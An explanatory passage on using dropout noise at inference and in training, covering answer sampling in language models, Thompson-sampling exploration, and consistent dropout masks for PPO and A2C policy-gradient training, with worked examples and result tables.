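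Lomeli and colleagues also tested random activations as a way to generate several answers and keep the best. The usual method, temperature sampling, picks each token at random from the model's probabilities, and the softmax temperature controls how varied the answers are. With both methods, they kept the answer with the highest average log-probability per token. Random activations did better than temperature sampling on Natural Questions, a set of real users' questions, but worse on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Overall, they judge random activations slightly inferior to SILU with temperature sampling.

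Variety matters here because it raises the chance that at least one answer is right. If each of ten answers is right with probability 0.2, that chance is 89% if the answers are independent but only 20% if they are all the same. But the selection method also has to pick the right answer. In one of the paper's examples, the model answered a question about the atomic number of indium 20 times. Five answers were 49, which is correct, but 14 were 5, and these had the higher average log-probability, so the method would have kept a wrong answer.

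### Exploring with one mask

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards which actions work well. It has to balance using the best action it knows against trying others that might be better. In a common method, epsilon-greedy, the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and sometimes picks one at random.

Thompson sampling draws one plausible model from the posterior and takes the best action under that model. With dropout, this means running one random pass and choosing the action with the highest value. Suppose action A has a value of 5 under every mask, while action B has a value of 2 under half the masks and 7 under the rest. B's average is 4.5, so an agent that averages the passes always chooses A. An agent that uses one random pass tries B half the time and can learn its true value. Epsilon-greedy with a 10% chance of a random choice would try B only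 5% of the time, and would do so even if B were worse under every mask.

In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani tested Thompson sampling on a simulated agent that moves around a two-dimensional world, collecting red circles and avoiding green ones. The agent had five possible actions, and its network used a dropout rate of 0.1. After an initial period of random moves, Thompson sampling reached an average reward above 1 within 25 batches of training, whereas epsilon-greedy took 175. But the epsilon-greedy network had no dropout, so some of the difference could come from dropout's effect on training.

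Thompson sampling stopped improving after about 1,000 batches. Gal and Ghahramani explain that it was still making random moves, while epsilon-greedy had stopped exploring by then. This fits Osband's objection that, with a fixed dropout rate, the spread across passes need not shrink as data accumulate. Exploration depends on that spread, but it has to be greatest where the agent has the least experience and fade as the agent learns.

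### Why training has to remember the mask

Another kind of reinforcement learning trains a policy, a network that gives each action a probability. After the agent acts, training raises the probability of actions that turned out well and lowers that of actions that turned out badly. Hausknecht and Wagener (2022), in *Consistent Dropout for Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, show that dropout disrupts this training if the program draws a new mask for the update.

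Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method, divides an action's probability under the current network by its probability when the agent took it. This ratio should measure how much training has changed the policy. To limit that change, PPO excludes good actions once their ratio rises above an upper limit, often 1.2, and bad actions once their ratio falls below a lower limit, often 0.8.

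Suppose the policy gives "left" a probability of 0.9 under dropout mask A and 0.3 under mask B. If the agent goes left under mask A and the update uses mask B, the ratio of the new probability to the old one is 0.3/0.9 = 0.33, even though no weight has changed.

| Mask when acting | Mask in the update | Ratio | If "left" was good | If "left" was bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1 | Normal update | Normal update |
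| A | B | 0.33 | A third of the normal weight | Ignored |
| B | A | 3 | Ignored | Three times the normal weight |
| B | B | 1 | Normal update | Normal update |

The solution, *consistent dropout*, is to store each mask with its action and use it again in the update. Hausknecht and Wagener prove that this gives the right gradient on average:

1. Treat the mask as part of the agent's choice. The probability of choosing mask *m* and action *a* in situation *s* is *P*(*m*) × *π*(*a* | *s*, *m*), where *π* is the policy.
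2. Take the logarithm, which turns the product into ln *P*(*m*) + ln *π*(*a* | *s*, *m*). The first term doesn't depend on the weights, so only the second contributes to the gradient.
3. The reward depends on the action and not on the mask, so the usual formula for the gradient still applies.

In the example, "left" comes from mask A three times as often as from mask B, so mask A should account for three quarters of the updates for "left". It does when the masks are stored, but it accounts for only half when new masks are used. In theory, averaging over many masks in the update with the correct weights would also work. Hausknecht and Wagener tried this with 100 masks, but the estimates were so noisy that training became unstable.

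They tested stored masks on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, with PPO and an older method called A2C. Scores are relative to training without dropout:

| Dropout rate | A2C, new masks | A2C, stored masks | PPO, new masks | PPO, stored masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

A2C has no limit on the ratio, so an action that is likely under one mask and almost impossible under another can cause a huge update. Stored masks also let PPO train a small GPT network, but with new masks the network did no better than random. PPO's results on Atari games were mixed. On Breakout at a dropout rate of 0.5, the relative score was 0.28 with stored masks and 0.53 with new ones.

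Each action comes from one random pass, so single-sample quality matters more here than variety. After training, there is little reason to keep the noise. For networks trained with stored masks, switching dropout off at evaluation improved the average score by 2% at a dropout rate of 0.1, 17% at 0.25 and 46% at 0.5.
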